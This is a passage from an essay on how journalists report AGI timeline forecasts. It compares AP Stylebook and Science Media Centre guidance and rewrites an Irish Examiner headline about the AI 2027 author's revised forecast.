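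The Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook in August 2023. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir summarises it as advising reporters to check company claims about the power of their technology and to avoid "focusing entirely on far-off futures". Hashim wants newsrooms to do almost the opposite and prepare the public for AGI. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since the AP objects only to focusing "entirely" on far-off futures, but a hurried editor could read the AP's advice as a reason to ignore forecasts.

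The AP stylebook's entry on AGI, reprinted in Associated Press' *AI*, sensibly tells reporters to consider a source's motives. But it also reports, without a name, date or probability, that some researchers think human-level AI would take "a very long time". In an interview in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Garance Burke, who led the work on the stylebook chapter, suggests asking how a system works, where people use it and who makes money from it. These are good questions about a product, but only the one about money helps much when judging a forecast.

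The Science Media Centre's *Guidelines for Science & Health Reporting* are older and in some ways more useful for forecasts. The centre, a British press office for science, wrote them after its head, Fiona Fox, gave evidence to the Leveson Inquiry into press standards. The guidelines recommend identifying the source well enough for readers to find it, quoting outside experts, and giving a realistic time frame for any new technology. They also advise against using quotation marks in headlines to "dress up overstatement". But they are written for stories about findings, so they don't explain how to report a forecast that something has a 30% chance of happening.

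Newer guidance hasn't filled the gap. A New Zealand desk guide from the Science Media Centre (2025) adapts the same rules. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists three additions to the Associated Press stylebook: "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding". Nieman Lab's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* advises reporters to examine the tests behind such a claim, which helps with announcements more than with forecasts.

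*When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes what may be the most relevant effort, a workshop for journalists in Washington. The policy researcher Helen Toner explained there why experts disagree so much about AGI timelines, and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke. The AI safety group FAR.AI and the Tarbell Center, where Hashim works, organised the workshop. The speakers take AGI seriously, so reporters would have needed to find committed sceptics elsewhere.

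Nobody seems to have tested whether reporters who follow any of this guidance make fewer mistakes. Lord Justice Leveson praised the Science Media Centre's guidelines for their "utility" and brevity, but that was his opinion. The closest evidence is about single habits. For example, health stories that quote an outside expert are exaggerated less often. Researchers could run a trial cheaply by giving 200 journalism students the same interview transcript, handing a checklist to half of them, and comparing the number of errors in the two groups' articles.

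### Rewriting a headline and opening

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The opening paragraph said that the expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and that AI would take longer to learn to code autonomously and therefore to speed up its own development. Neither the headline nor the paragraph gives a date, and both describe a forecast about AI's abilities as a forecast of human extinction.

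A version of exactly the same length could read:

**AI doom scenario's author now expects AGI later, around 2030**

AI 2027 is a scenario with one ending in which AI kills everyone. Its lead author now expects AI to match top experts at almost all mental work around 2030 instead of 2028, but says there is "lots of uncertainty".

| Change | Cost in space | Effect on interest |
|---|---|---|
| The headline forecasts AGI instead of the "destruction of humanity" | Saves two words | A large loss, since an abbreviation frightens nobody |
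| "Doom" now describes the scenario | Ten words to explain the ending | Keeps much of the drama |
| The paragraph defines the milestone | Eight words | Slower to read, but easier to picture than "AGI" |
| It gives the new and old dates | Four words | Makes the news clearer |
| It includes Kokotajlo's hedge | Seven words | A slightly weaker ending |
| It omits coding and self-improvement | Saves 17 words | Loses the reason the delay matters |

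In the rewrite, "doom" still leaves out the more hopeful ending, and "expects" doesn't make clear that 2030 is a median. Kokotajlo's post didn't make that clear either, so the reporter would have had to ask him. The second paragraph could give the odds and explain why automated coding matters. The 2034 date can go later in the article, with a note that it came from a model using a colleague's assumptions.

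Rewording can't fix every inaccurate headline. Voss's October article was headlined "Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034". An accurate headline of the same length would be "Former OpenAI researcher moves AI forecasts slightly earlier", but that reverses the story, and the news was already two months old. An editor who had checked would probably have dropped the story.
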